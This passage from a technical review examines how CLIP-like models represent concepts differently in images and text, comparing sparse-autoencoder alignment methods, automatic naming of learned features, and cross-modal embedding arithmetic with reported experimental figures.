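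In CLIP, an image atom and a text atom for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, which is an angle of about 55 degrees. Two atoms for policemen were 0.50 apart, or about 60 degrees. Atoms with higher correlations tended to be closer together, but even among pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8, the distances clustered well above zero. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2, and in larger versions of all four models.

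If these figures are right, a text direction is a useful but rough guide to an image concept. Cosines of 0.50 and 0.58 are far higher than expected for unrelated directions, but a score for "baseball" would keep only 58% of the image's baseball content, and most of the text direction's length would be perpendicular to the image direction.

Lee and colleagues also give a proof that at least one concept must have different directions in images and in text whenever the average cosine between matching images and captions is below 1. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts in the same amounts, with no constant offset. Real captions don't meet this assumption. If a photograph shows a dog and grass in equal amounts and its caption mentions only the dog, their cosine is 0.71 even if each concept has the same direction in images and in text. The theorem therefore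 adds little to the evidence from the measured distances.

### The cost of sharing an atom

Their analysis of the penalties is more useful. Take a single concept whose image and text directions have a cosine of ρ, and suppose the autoencoder has atoms to spare. Without a penalty, the best solution is one atom for each direction, which rebuilds both perfectly. With the penalty of Dhimoïla and colleagues, given a weight λ, the best solution changes when

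λ > 2(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Above this value of λ, a single atom halfway between the two directions replaces both. It loses (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared length in each modality. For the baseball atoms, with ρ = 0.58, the replacement happens at λ = 0.53, and the shared atom loses 21%. The group-sparse penalty has a similar threshold and a second one above which the best solution no longer represents the concept.

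A shortage of atoms also forces directions to merge, but not necessarily the image and text directions for the same concept. Reconstruction favors merging directions that are close together, regardless of their meaning. The image direction for baseball might share an atom with the image direction for softball instead of with the text direction for baseball.

To get shared features without merging the two autoencoders, Lee and colleagues renumber the text atoms, leaving all directions unchanged. A standard matching algorithm pairs each text atom with one image atom to maximize the total correlation. The next table compares this method with the alternatives on CLIP, using the same total number of parameters for each. The retrieval columns show how often comparing activations ranked the right match first on MSCOCO.

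| Method | Reconstruction error | Image to text | Text to image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| One, with Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| One, with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Two, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Matching more than doubled the retrieval rates without worsening reconstruction, but the advantage depends on the setting. With the large OpenCLIP model, image-to-text retrieval was 27.4% for matched atoms and 27.1% with the Iso-Energy penalty. With the same model, ImageNet accuracy was 42.4% for matched atoms, compared with 50.9% for a single autoencoder with no penalty.

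The Iso-Energy row is also not a test of the original method, because Lee and colleagues added the penalty to a top-K autoencoder. Dhimoïla and colleagues designed it for matching pursuit, which splits CLIP's concepts more severely than top-K does, even without the penalty.

More importantly, the retrieval test compares which atoms are active and how strongly, so matching would work just as well if every matched pair pointed in exactly the same direction. The table is good evidence that co-activation finds useful correspondences, but the evidence that the directions differ comes from the distances.

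### Merging distinct directions or splitting shared ones

Controlled experiments on artificial data have shown both errors. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that an ordinary autoencoder split directions that were practically identical. Lee and colleagues built embeddings with 1,024 shared concepts and varied the distance between the image and text directions. A single autoencoder merged directions that were close but distinct, which made its reconstructions and atoms less accurate. Two separate autoencoders avoided this, but the single autoencoder did better when the directions were identical.

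It is therefore unclear whether the penalty repairs false splits or forces false merges in real models. Reconstruction error provides partial evidence, because merging distinct directions increases it. With the penalty of Dhimoïla and colleagues, the error rose from 0.141 to 0.163 (about 16%) on CLIP. In the other five models, it rose by less than 5%. That is less than one would expect if the penalty had merged many directions as far apart as the baseball atoms, although other atoms can partly compensate for such merges.

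Taken literally, the theory also predicts that the penalty mostly joins atoms that already point in nearly the same direction, because the penalty's weight is so small. Dhimoïla and colleagues set it to about 0.0001. According to the formula for a single concept, a weight that small should merge two directions only if their cosine is above 0.9999. If the reconstruction error is an average over CLIP's 512 coordinates, the penalty would count for more, but the cosine would still have to be at least about 0.95.

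But the theory probably leaves out something important. In practice, the penalty had almost no effect below a weight of 0.0001, and above 0.001 it produced atoms that were active for every input. Such atoms make the activations of all images and captions more similar without representing any concept. The formula doesn't predict this, because it covers only one concept at a time. With thousands of concepts and only 20 active atoms per embedding, many dictionaries have nearly the same error, so a very small penalty can determine which one training produces.

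Both groups may therefore be right about different concepts. For some concepts, the image and text directions may be close enough for one atom to represent both with little loss, while for others they are as far apart as the baseball pair. The distribution of distances between directions from separate autoencoders, broken down by how common each concept is, would help to test this. Lee and colleagues suggest that common concepts may be better aligned, because aligning a concept that appears in many image-text pairs reduces the contrastive loss more.

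### Whether biases remove the mean offset first

The offset between the image mean and the text mean can make a concept with one direction appear to have two. An autoencoder without an output bias has to reconstruct both means from its atoms. It can use dedicated atoms, as the near-copies in the previous experiments suggest, or it can tilt every image atom slightly towards the image mean and every text atom slightly towards the text mean. In the second case, the image atom and the text atom for baseball would differ even if CLIP encoded baseball in the same direction for images and text.

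The design of Papadimitriou and colleagues has an encoder bias but no output bias, so some atoms must represent the image and text means. These atoms would be very active, fire for only one modality and separate images from text perfectly, which matches what they found. The cosines that Liang and colleagues measured imply that the image mean makes up almost half of a CLIP image embedding's squared length. A good part of the activation that Papadimitriou and colleagues assign to single-modality atoms may therefore come from the mean offset rather than from concepts.

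An output bias shared by both modalities solves only part of the problem. If it lies midway between the two means, each mean is still half the offset away, about 0.41 in CLIP, and atoms have to make up the difference. Kaushik and colleagues give each modality its own output bias, so their model can represent the offset without using any atoms. Their ordinary autoencoder has only one bias, so some of the improvement in their table may come from the second bias rather than the group-sparse penalty. Training a model with two biases and no penalty would separate the two effects.

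In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, each autoencoder has its own bias terms, which can absorb at least some of its modality's mean. Even if they absorbed none of it, tilting would probably not explain the distances. Suppose an image embedding is the sum of the mean, with a length of 0.69, and eight equally strong concepts at right angles to it and to one another. The concepts have a combined length of 0.73, so each contributes 0.26. If the eight atoms share the mean equally, each also includes 0.09 of it, about a third of its concept's contribution. With a similar tilt on the text side, two atoms for the same concept would have a cosine of about 0.9, but the cosines for the baseball and policeman atoms are only 0.58 and 0.50. An atom that included much more than an equal share of the mean could tilt further, so it would still be worth repeating the measurement on centered embeddings.

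### Whether firing together means the same thing

The weaker assumption in Lee and colleagues' argument is that atoms that activate together represent the same concept. A correlation of 0.67 means that one atom's activation accounts for about 45% of the variation in the other's. The image atom could therefore represent a baseball scene, with its grass, uniforms and crowd, while the text atom represents the game itself. One would expect these different meanings to have different directions. Such pairs are common because everyday photographs show objects in their usual surroundings. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that co-activation may be a less accurate guide when the data are noisy or the captions fit the images loosely.

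Autoencoders are also inconsistent from one training run to the next. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the random starting point, and paired atoms across runs to maximize their similarity. The average cosine between paired atoms was 0.16 for all 4,096 atoms and 0.92 for the 512 most active ones, which account for about 99% of all activation. Atoms for rare concepts such as "yaks" tend to be unstable. Some of the distance between an image atom and a text atom could therefore come from randomness in the autoencoder's training rather than from how CLIP encodes the concept.

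The natural control is to train two autoencoders on images alone, match their atoms by co-activation in the same way, and measure the distances between matched atoms. If pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8 were 0.05 apart, the larger distances between images and text would reflect a difference between the modalities. If they were 0.4 apart, the image-text distances would not be evidence of such a difference. The first outcome is more likely for common concepts because the most active atoms are highly stable, but that stability was measured in another model with a different kind of autoencoder.

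A second control would test whether image and text atoms match in meaning, using photographs that show a concept outside its usual surroundings, such as a baseball on a kitchen table, and captions that describe the same scenes. If the image atom for baseball fires for a stadium without a ball but not for the ball on the table, it should not count as a match for the word. Kaushik and colleagues partly address this by using a separate CLIP model to measure the similarity between images and captions that activate the same atom. But that model was also trained on captions, and it will probably rate a stadium and the word "baseball" as similar.

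### Building shared features into CLIP's training

Another approach is to train a new model in which images and text have to use the same features. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) modifies CLIP by setting all negative numbers in the embedding to zero and making the embedding much longer, with 55,296 coordinates in the main model. The model is still trained contrastively, without an autoencoder. Each coordinate serves as an atom, and on average about 365 of them (0.66%) are active at a time.

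When no coordinate is negative, the training objective encourages shared features because only coordinates active in both an image and a caption can add to their similarity. If images used one set of coordinates and captions another, every similarity would be zero and the model could not tell the right caption from the wrong ones. A coordinate that is active only for images adds nothing to image-caption similarity and takes up part of the embedding's fixed length. Training an autoencoder for reconstruction does not discourage single-modality atoms in this way, because they help rebuild the embedding.

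Small-scale experiments showed that both changes are necessary. Removing negative numbers without adding coordinates lowered accuracy, and adding coordinates without removing negative numbers did not improve it. Forcing sparsity from the start, either by keeping only the 512 largest coordinates or by penalizing the total size of all coordinates, worked less well than letting sparsity develop during training.

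The full model, trained on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, averaged 75.6% on six zero-shot classification tests, against 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP model of the same size. On ImageNet alone, it was slightly worse, at 77.1% against 78.0%. It was also worse at matching MSCOCO images and captions. It ranked the right image first for 43.7% of captions, against 45.5% for the ordinary model, and a right caption first for 59.9% of images, against 62.7%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while MSCOCO captions often mention several.

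A coordinate shared by images and text may not mean the same thing in both. Contrastive training could well produce a coordinate that fires for stadiums in images and for the word "baseball" in captions, because it would help the model match them. The result also leaves open whether existing CLIP models use the same directions for images and text, because the sparse model learned its features under a constraint that CLIP's training does not include.

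## Naming learned image features by their closest words

The atoms of a sparse autoencoder have no names, so they must be matched to words before they can explain an image. Two methods do this automatically with CLIP's text encoder. DN-CBM gives each atom the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it. CLIP-Dissect chooses the word whose concept scores across many images most closely track the atom's activations.

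### DN-CBM step by step

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, build a concept bottleneck model from concepts that the image encoder already represents, instead of a list that someone wrote in advance:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings of CC3M, a collection of about three million web images. For the CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, it has 8,192 atoms.
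2. Embed the 20,000 most common English words and give each atom the word with the highest cosine to it.
3. Train a sparse linear classifier on the atoms' activations. The same named atoms serve every dataset, and only the classifier changes.

The classifier has no intercept, which is reasonable here because an activation of zero means the atom didn't fire and so provides no evidence. A raw CLIP score of zero doesn't have that meaning.

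With the ResNet-50 model, DN-CBM classified 72.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier on the original embeddings and 67.5% for a label-free bottleneck. As with other bottlenecks, this accuracy is not evidence that the names are right.

### How the gap affects the nearest word

Choosing a word for one atom, d, is like ranking words for one image. The text mean adds the same amount, d·μT, to every word's score, so it cannot change which word scores highest.

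The image mean can change which word scores highest when an atom contains part of it. Suppose the atom is d = kμI + e, where k is the amount of the image mean it contains and e is the rest of the atom. The score then includes kμI·b_j, where b_j is again the part that distinguishes word j. This term favors words near the image mean, whatever the atom represents.

For example, suppose an atom of length 1 has a component of 0.95 along a direction for stripes and 0.30 along the image mean. "Striped" has a cosine of 0.30 with the stripes direction and −0.05 with the image mean, so it scores 0.270. "Fabric" has cosines of 0.25 and 0.15, so it scores 0.283 and becomes the name, although "striped" fits the stripes direction better.

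Rao and colleagues' autoencoder formula has no output bias, so the atoms would have to rebuild the whole image mean. The earlier design they followed does include an output bias, so their actual atoms may contain less of the mean. Training on centered embeddings is safer than subtracting the image mean from a finished atom, because the atom contains an unknown share of that mean.

*CFM* (2026) instead multiplies each concept vector by 1.33 and adds the autoencoder's output bias before naming it. The multiplication reduces the bias's relative weight. The sum resembles a real image embedding, which is what CLIP learned to compare with text. But if the bias is close to the image mean, adding it brings back the preference for words near that mean.

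The wording of the candidates also affects which name an atom gets. *CFM* reports that the usual zero-shot templates favor nouns, so it puts each vocabulary item into several grammatical forms and gives each atom the closest one.

Even a perfectly centered atom can be named with a related word instead of the correct one, because a concept may have different directions in images and in text. Lee and colleagues matched the image atom for baseball to a text atom with a cosine of 0.58. If the word "baseball" had the same cosine with the image atom, the atom would be named "stadium" instead, with a cosine of 0.60.

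### Filtering out weak names

Nearest-word naming always returns a word, even when none fits. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore accept a name only if its cosine similarity with the atom is above 0.42 and more than twice the second-best word's. In their main autoencoder, 140 of 6,144 atoms passed all the tests.

Some of the other 98% of names may still be correct. The vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so an atom for blue could have the right name and still fail because the second-closest word is nearly as close. Broad words cause a different problem, since "mammal" can be close to both a cat atom and a dog atom.

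Adding the same constant to every cosine can also change whether a name passes the thresholds, even though the closest word stays the same. Cosines of 0.45 and 0.20 pass both tests. Adding 0.10 to each gives 0.55 and 0.30, which lowers the ratio to 1.8, so the name fails.

Zaigrajew and colleagues had a similar problem with the autoencoder's learned bias. Subtracting it from the word embeddings lowered the cosines of good matches from about 0.5 to about 0.2, so they didn't subtract it. They considered this safe because over 95% of words had the same best-matching atom either way. But naming an atom requires ranking words for that atom, and they only checked the ranking of atoms for each word.

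### CLIP-Dissect step by step

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, describe individual neurons in vision networks, including networks that have no text encoder:

1. Use CLIP to compute the score of every vocabulary word for every image in a probe set. Each word now has a list of scores, one per image.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record the neuron's activation for each one, averaged over positions in the image.
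3. Give the neuron the word whose list of scores best matches its list of activations.

The calculation doesn't use the neuron's direction, so that direction doesn't have to lie in CLIP's space or align with a text direction. The procedure also works for atoms, and *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it to match atoms to concepts.

The gap can still affect the third step, because each word has its own average score. Suppose a neuron's activations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at 0.8 with the scores for "striped" and at 0.6 with those for "grass". Both words' scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, but "striped" averages 0.20 and "grass" averages 0.13. The cosine between the list of activations and the list of scores is then 0.760 for "striped" and 0.763 for "grass", so the method picks "grass" despite its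 lower correlation.

Label-free bottlenecks prevent this error by standardizing each word's scores over the images, so that the cosine ranks words by their correlation with the neuron.

Oikarinen and Weng compared four ways of matching the lists. They tested them on the 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron's correct name is its class name, and allowed only class names as candidates. The table shows how often each way chose the correct name.

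| Matching rule | ImageNet probe images | Average over four probe sets |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 15.9% | 10.4% |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 61.2% |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 68.4% |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 76.8% |

One proposed explanation for cosine's poor performance is that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Another is that words differ in their average scores. Repeating the test with standardized scores would show how much each contributes.

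SoftWPMI, the rule they adopted, takes the 100 images that activate the neuron most and converts CLIP's scores for each image into probabilities over the vocabulary. Anything that raises every word's score equally for an image, such as the text mean, cancels in this conversion. The rule then combines the probabilities across the images and subtracts a penalty for words that also fit the other neurons in the layer.

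The penalty removes much of a word's built-in advantage, but not necessarily all. In WPMI, a simpler version that gives 28 images full weight, the penalty has a multiplier of 0.6, which cancels about 60% of the advantage. SoftWPMI uses a multiplier of 1, which would cancel nearly all of the advantage if the images had full weight, but it gives them weights between 0.97 and 0.998, so the cancellation is less exact.

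Pattern matching cannot correct errors in CLIP's scores, such as a high score for "tail" when a cat's tail is out of view. In early layers, CLIP-Dissect labeled one neuron "zebra", though it probably detects stripes, and did not identify another neuron's response to white backgrounds.

Using scores for all kinds of images has the advantage that CLIP-Dissect can name concepts missing from the probe images. When the probes were CIFAR-100 photographs, which include no dogs or birds, it still found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. A person looking at the same photographs would be unlikely to suggest "little blue heron" for a neuron whose top images show dolphins and dinosaurs.

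### How often the names are right

The 95% accuracy on output neurons came from an easy test, because each neuron had learned to detect one class and the right name was on the list. Hidden neurons are a harder test. Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators compare the names of 500 randomly chosen neurons with the ten images that activated each one most. A match counted as 1, a partial match as 0.5 and a mismatch as 0.

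The average was 0.655 overall and ranged from 0.41 to 0.82 across layers. "Partial match" included names that were accurate but too broad, so the average does not show how many names were wrong and how many were only too broad. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of neurons, and one answered yes and the other no for only 2.4%.

In a larger study, crowd workers rated the names 3.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.61 for randomly chosen words. The difference is clear, but random words scored not far below the neutral rating of 3, so these ratings are a rough measure of accuracy.

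Oikarinen and Weng also used the names to predict the network's output. For each image, they found the neuron in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the predicted class, then guessed the class from that neuron's name alone. The guess was right for 10.3% of images, compared with 0.1% by chance. Even perfect names would not give 100% accuracy, because the neuron that contributes most often detects something other than the class.

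For DN-CBM, Rao and colleagues asked 22 people about 15 atoms, five each with high, intermediate and low cosine similarity to their names. Participants saw 12 top images from three datasets for each atom and rated whether the images shared a concept and whether the name described it. Atoms closer to their names had more consistent images, and the images for some atoms in the lowest group seemed to have no common theme.

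The atoms also did better than nine of CLIP's neurons named by CLIP-Dissect. But this comparison changed both the features and the naming method, so it doesn't show which method gives better names. Testing that would require naming the same atoms with both methods.

A second check used SUNAttributes, a set of scene photographs that people labelled with 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues named atoms with these attributes and measured the overlap between the atoms' predictions and the human labels. On average, 18.3% of the attributes that either source assigned to a photograph appeared in both. Plain CLIP scores for the same attributes gave a higher overlap, 22.0%. A constant offset cannot explain the low overlap, because both methods used a separate threshold for each attribute, which would absorb it.

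Some names are too broad or misleading because the vocabulary lacks a better word. Two atoms both had the name "bridge", and adding more specific phrases changed their names to "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". Removing "bridge" from the vocabulary changed the names to "prague" and "lisbon", cities with well-known bridges of those two kinds.

Rao and colleagues tested the names more directly with an intervention. They trained a classifier that used five atoms per class on a version of Waterbirds where every training image showed a bird on its usual background. They then sorted the ten atoms by name into birds, such as "gull" and "sparrow", and everything else, such as "beach" and "forest".

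| Atoms kept | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 71.3% | 57.5% |
| Only bird names | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| Only other names | 28.5% | 28.8% |

The names therefore separated birds from backgrounds well. The test would have given the same result if the atoms named "gull" and "ducks" had swapped names, and it provides little information about the atom named "clic".

### Labeling atoms from their top images

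A person or a captioning model can instead label an atom from the images that activate it most. This avoids comparing image embeddings with text embeddings, so the gap cannot bias the choice of words. A constant shared by all the image embeddings also has little effect on which images activate the atom most. Rocchi and colleagues describe human annotation as still the standard way to give meaning to features in vision models.

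A neuron's label depends on who or what writes it. Both CLIP-Dissect and human annotators called one neuron in an early layer "underwater" when it was probably detecting blue. MILAN is a captioning model that learned from human descriptions of neurons. On the output neurons of the ImageNet classifier, its labels had an average similarity of 0.28 to the class names, where 1 means the same meaning, compared with 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect choosing from 20,000 words. MILAN dates from 2022, and a current model would probably write better captions.

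The images that activate a feature most strongly can also suggest a narrower meaning than the feature has. Oikarinen and Weng found that names usually fitted images from the top 0.1% of activations, but many images from the top 1% or 5% were only loosely related to the names. If an object and its surroundings appear together in all the top images, those images can't show whether the feature responds to the object or the surroundings.

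Most of Sparse CLIP's features fire for both images and words, so Qin and colleagues look at the words that activate each feature most as well as the images. They name each feature by its top words from a vocabulary of 98,619. These names usually agreed with the images, but one feature fired for images of British money, buildings and food, while in text it fired mostly for city names. Naming it from the words alone would have made the label too narrow.

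A label that fits the examples used to write it may fail on new ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this for neurons that respond to pieces of text. It found a descriptive rule for 79% of randomly chosen neurons, but only 26% passed a test on held-out data. The rate for image features could differ. One could measure it by asking people to predict, from the label alone, which new images activate an atom, using images from the whole range of activations.

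## When adding a text direction to an image embedding fails

Cross-modal vector arithmetic adds or subtracts text embeddings to change what an image embedding represents. For example, if a text direction represents stripes, adding it to the image embedding of a plain shirt should give roughly the embedding of a striped one. This requires a more accurate direction than scoring, which only has to rank words or images correctly, because the edited embedding has to be close to the one the image encoder would produce for the changed picture.

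Embedding arithmetic is older than CLIP. With word embeddings, "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" gives roughly "Rome". *Joint Visual Textual Embedding for Multimodal Style Search* describes a similar pattern that Kiros and colleagues found across images and text. They subtracted "blue" from the vector of a blue car photograph, added "red", and got the vector of a red car. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021), which introduced the CLIP-like model ALIGN, added or subtracted only one text embedding from an image embedding, then searched for the nearest images. Equal weights worked well in its examples, but weighting the text twice as heavily as the image worked best.

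### One text, a difference or a removal

As before, let the image embedding be v = μI + a and a text embedding be t = μT + b. Let λ be the step size and u be the text direction scaled to length 1.

| Edit | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add one text | v + λt | μI + a + λb + λμT |
| Add a difference | v + λ(t₂ − t₁) | μI + a + λ(b₂ − b₁) |
| Remove a direction | v − (v·u)u | v without its component along u |

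Subtracting one text embedding from another cancels the text mean, μT, because both embeddings contain it. Adding a single text embedding scaled by λ also adds λμT, which is unrelated to what the text describes.

The average cosines that Liang and colleagues measured in CLIP give a rough idea of how far this moves the result. The average image lies at about 0.38 along the direction of the mean offset, and the average text at about −0.43. Adding an image embedding and a text embedding with equal weight and rescaling the sum to length 1 gives a point at about −0.03, roughly halfway between the image and text regions. If ALIGN's embeddings are arranged like CLIP's, its two-to-one weighting would move the point farther toward the text region, to about −0.2.

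A query made by adding a text embedding to an image embedding can still retrieve the right picture. The text mean changes the order of the candidates only if some of them lie noticeably closer to text in general than others, as when ranking images for one word. The displacement matters more when another program uses the edited vector directly. For example, an image generator trained on real image embeddings may produce poor results from a vector unlike any in its training data.

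### Single captions on FashionIQ

Dhimoïla and colleagues tested single captions on FashionIQ, a dataset for searching clothing photographs. Each query combines a source image with a caption that describes how the target image differs from the source. They illustrate the task with a ruby as the source, the caption "is not red but blue", and a sapphire as the target.

They made one set of queries by adding the whole caption embedding to the image embedding, and another by adding only the caption's shared atoms, which fire for both images and captions in their autoencoder. The out-of-distribution score is how accurately the distance rule from their centering tests distinguishes queries from real target images, where 0.5 is chance. The retrieval score is the average of how often the target ranked in the top 10 and how often it ranked in the top 50.

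| Model | Out-of-distribution, whole caption | Out-of-distribution, shared atoms | Retrieval, image alone | Retrieval, whole caption | Retrieval, shared atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.567 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| CLIP, large | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.630 | 0.743 | 0.750 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.647 | 0.788 | 0.790 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.669 | 0.818 | 0.820 |
| SigLIP | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.686 | 0.794 | 0.812 |
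| SigLIP 2 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.683 | 0.787 | 0.798 |

(For CLIP with shared atoms, the main text of the paper gives an out-of-distribution score of 0.77 and an appendix gives 0.63. The other scores agree.)

Whole captions moved the queries well away from real images, as expected from the text mean. Yet retrieval was almost as good as with shared atoms, which improved it by only 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. This would make sense if the text mean adds nearly the same amount to every candidate image's score. Successful retrieval is therefore weak evidence that an edited vector resembles a real image embedding.

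Dhimoïla and colleagues describe the restricted queries as in-distribution, but their scores of 0.61 to 0.77 are still above 0.5. Part of the improvement may also come from taking a shorter step. The source image alone is perfectly in-distribution, so shrinking the caption's contribution should lower the score regardless of which atoms are removed. The text-only atoms include those with the highest energy, so dropping them probably shortens the added vector considerably. Testing queries that add the centered caption, t − μT, and queries that add the whole caption at a lower weight would help separate the effect of a shorter step from the effect of removing text-only atoms.

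### What a difference leaves in

Even after the text mean is cancelled, a text direction still differs from the image direction for the same concept. Lee and colleagues matched an image atom and a text atom for baseball in CLIP, and the two had a cosine of 0.58. Suppose the word "baseball" has the same cosine with the direction that represents baseball in images. A step of length 1 along the word's direction then moves the image embedding 0.58 along that image direction and 0.81 perpendicular to it, since 0.58² + 0.81² is about 1.

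A larger step does not help. Moving 1.00 towards baseball takes a step of 1.72, which also moves the embedding 1.40 sideways. A smaller step reduces both the sideways movement and the intended change. The numbers will differ between concepts, and 0.58 is the cosine between two learned atoms, not between an atom and a word.

Replacing "baseball" with the difference "baseball" minus "tennis" may reduce this error, depending on whether the words' sideways parts cancel. Suppose each word has a cosine of 0.58 with its own image direction. If both words have the same sideways part, the subtraction removes it along with the text mean, and the edit points exactly from tennis to baseball. If their sideways parts are at right angles to each other and to both image directions, they do not cancel. When the image directions are also at right angles to each other, the difference between the words still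 has a cosine of 0.58 with the difference between the image directions, so the subtraction has not improved the direction.

For randomly chosen image-caption pairs, the average effect is easy to work out. The dot product of the image difference and the caption difference is

(v₁ − v₂)·(t₁ − t₂) = a₁·b₁ + a₂·b₂ − a₁·b₂ − a₂·b₁

The last two terms compare images with the wrong captions and average about zero after centering, which leaves only the agreement between centered images and their own captions. The difference between two random images therefore aligns with the difference between their captions about as well as a centered image aligns with its centered caption. Liu and colleagues found an average cosine of only about 0.32 between matching pairs after centering, so differences should give a similar figure. Some of the disagreement comes from details that captions leave out, and closely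 matched pairs that differ in one respect could align better.

Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, model the difference between an image embedding and its caption embedding as a constant offset c plus random noise ε. Subtracting one pair's difference from another's cancels c but leaves ε₁ − ε₂, whose average squared length is twice that of a single ε if the two are independent. To test whether c is constant, they averaged the differences in groups of 100 pairs and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.99 between the group averages. Because averaging 100 pairs removes most of the noise, this result shows that the average offset is stable but gives little information about any single edit.

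### Edits that use differences

*DeltaEdit* (2023) uses differences between embeddings to edit images without training on text. During training, a network learns to use the difference between two images' CLIP embeddings to predict the matching change in the settings of StyleGAN, an image generator. To make an edit, the user supplies a source phrase and a target phrase, and the difference between their embeddings replaces the image difference. A simpler design trained on the target image's embedding and replaced it with a text embedding at the editing stage, and the paper attributes that design's problems to the modality gap. *DeltaSpace* (2023) extends the approach to diffusion models, another kind of image generator.

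*DeltaEdit* describes image differences and text differences as extremely close to each other. Subtraction alone gives the two sets a shared center, because differences between randomly ordered pairs average zero, whether or not a particular image difference points the same way as its text difference. The cosines between matching differences would be a better test of whether their directions agree. The editing network may also tolerate some movement off the intended direction, because it only outputs changes to the generator's settings, and the generator was built to produce realistic pictures.

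Image search gives a stricter test of text differences. *Embedding Arithmetic of Multimodal Queries for Image Retrieval* (Couairon, Douze and colleagues, 2021) introduced the SIMAT dataset for this purpose. Each query has an image and two words, one for something in the image and one for its replacement. The method adds λ times the difference between the word embeddings to the image embedding, then retrieves the nearest image. A separate image-text model, OSCAR, judges whether the result shows the requested change. According to *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022), SIMAT has 6,000 images and 18,000 queries, built from 645 captions that each name a subject, a relation and an object.

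Couairon and colleagues found that unmodified CLIP embeddings were poorly suited to these edits and that fine-tuning on MSCOCO greatly improved them. The text mean cannot explain the poor results, because subtracting one text embedding from another cancels it. Mismatched image and text directions would explain them, but so would a badly chosen step size. CLIP's text embeddings are fairly similar to one another, so the difference between two words can be short. If two words have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their difference has a length of only 0.45, and with λ = 1 the nearest image may still show the original object.

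The step size also makes a later result harder to interpret. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) compared fine-tuned versions of CLIP on SIMAT with λ = 1. Fine-tuning with CLIP's usual loss gave a score of 36.02, and losses that reduced the gap raised the score by 18%. A smaller mean offset can't have caused this directly, because subtracting one text embedding from another cancels the offset. The new losses include a term that spreads embeddings more evenly over the space, which probably lengthens the difference vectors between words. The improvement could come from better directions or from larger steps. Choosing the best λ separately for each model would help distinguish the two.

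### Steering with directions learned from images

Lee and colleagues used text to choose a direction but took the direction itself from images. For each of the 80 object categories in MSCOCO, they found the text atom whose average activation rose most when captions mentioned the object. They then looked up the matching image atom and added its direction to the embeddings of 100 test images that did not show the object. They ranked all the test images by cosine similarity to each edited embedding and checked whether images of the target object came first.

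This procedure avoids both problems with text directions. The step includes no text mean, and if the image atom is correct, the step has no sideways part caused by a difference between the encoders. The matched atoms steered images towards the target categories better than atoms from the single autoencoders tested, including those trained with the alignment penalties.

The comparison did not include plain text embeddings, so it doesn't show how much worse adding a word's own embedding would be. The most useful control would add the text atom paired with each image atom, using the same step size. If the two directions differ by 50 or 60 degrees, the text atom should do clearly worse.

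The test also doesn't measure what happens to the rest of the image. A large enough step towards "pizza" will retrieve pizzas from almost any starting image, and each one counts as a success. FashionIQ and SIMAT are stricter here because the right answer depends on both the source image and the requested change.

### Removing a direction

Removing a text direction has the opposite weakness, because it can leave much of the concept behind. In the baseball example, if an image embedding contains an amount s of baseball along the image direction, its component along the text direction is 0.58s. Subtracting that component lowers the baseball content by 0.58 × 0.58s, or about 0.34s, so 66% of it remains. The edit also adds a component of 0.47s perpendicular to the image direction.

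Checking the edited embedding against the same word would miss the failure. Removing the text direction for "baseball" makes the embedding's dot product with that direction exactly zero, so the concept appears to be gone. A classifier trained on images with and without baseball could still detect most of it. SpLiCE's edits, which set a word's weight to zero, also use text directions, so they need an image-based check too.

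Without centering, removing a concept affects images that do not show it almost as much as images that do. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a cosine of 0.25 with "dog" and a photograph of a bridge has a cosine of 0.18. The edit subtracts 0.25 times the text direction from the dog embedding and 0.18 times that direction from the bridge embedding. Most of the change to the dog embedding is therefore unrelated to dogs. After centering both modalities, an image unrelated to dogs should have a cosine near zero with "dog", so the edit should hardly change its embedding.

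### "Not red" and opposites

Another way to reduce a concept is to add its negation or its opposite. This would work if CLIP placed "not red" or an antonym in the direction opposite to the original word, with a cosine of −1. Bhalla and colleagues tested this while checking whether negative weights in SpLiCE had a sensible meaning. They put "not" in front of every word in their vocabulary and also embedded 71 pairs of antonyms from MIT States:

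| Pair | Average cosine before centering | Average cosine after centering |
|---|---|---|
| A concept and "not" plus the concept | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| A concept and its antonym | 0.72 | 0.14 |

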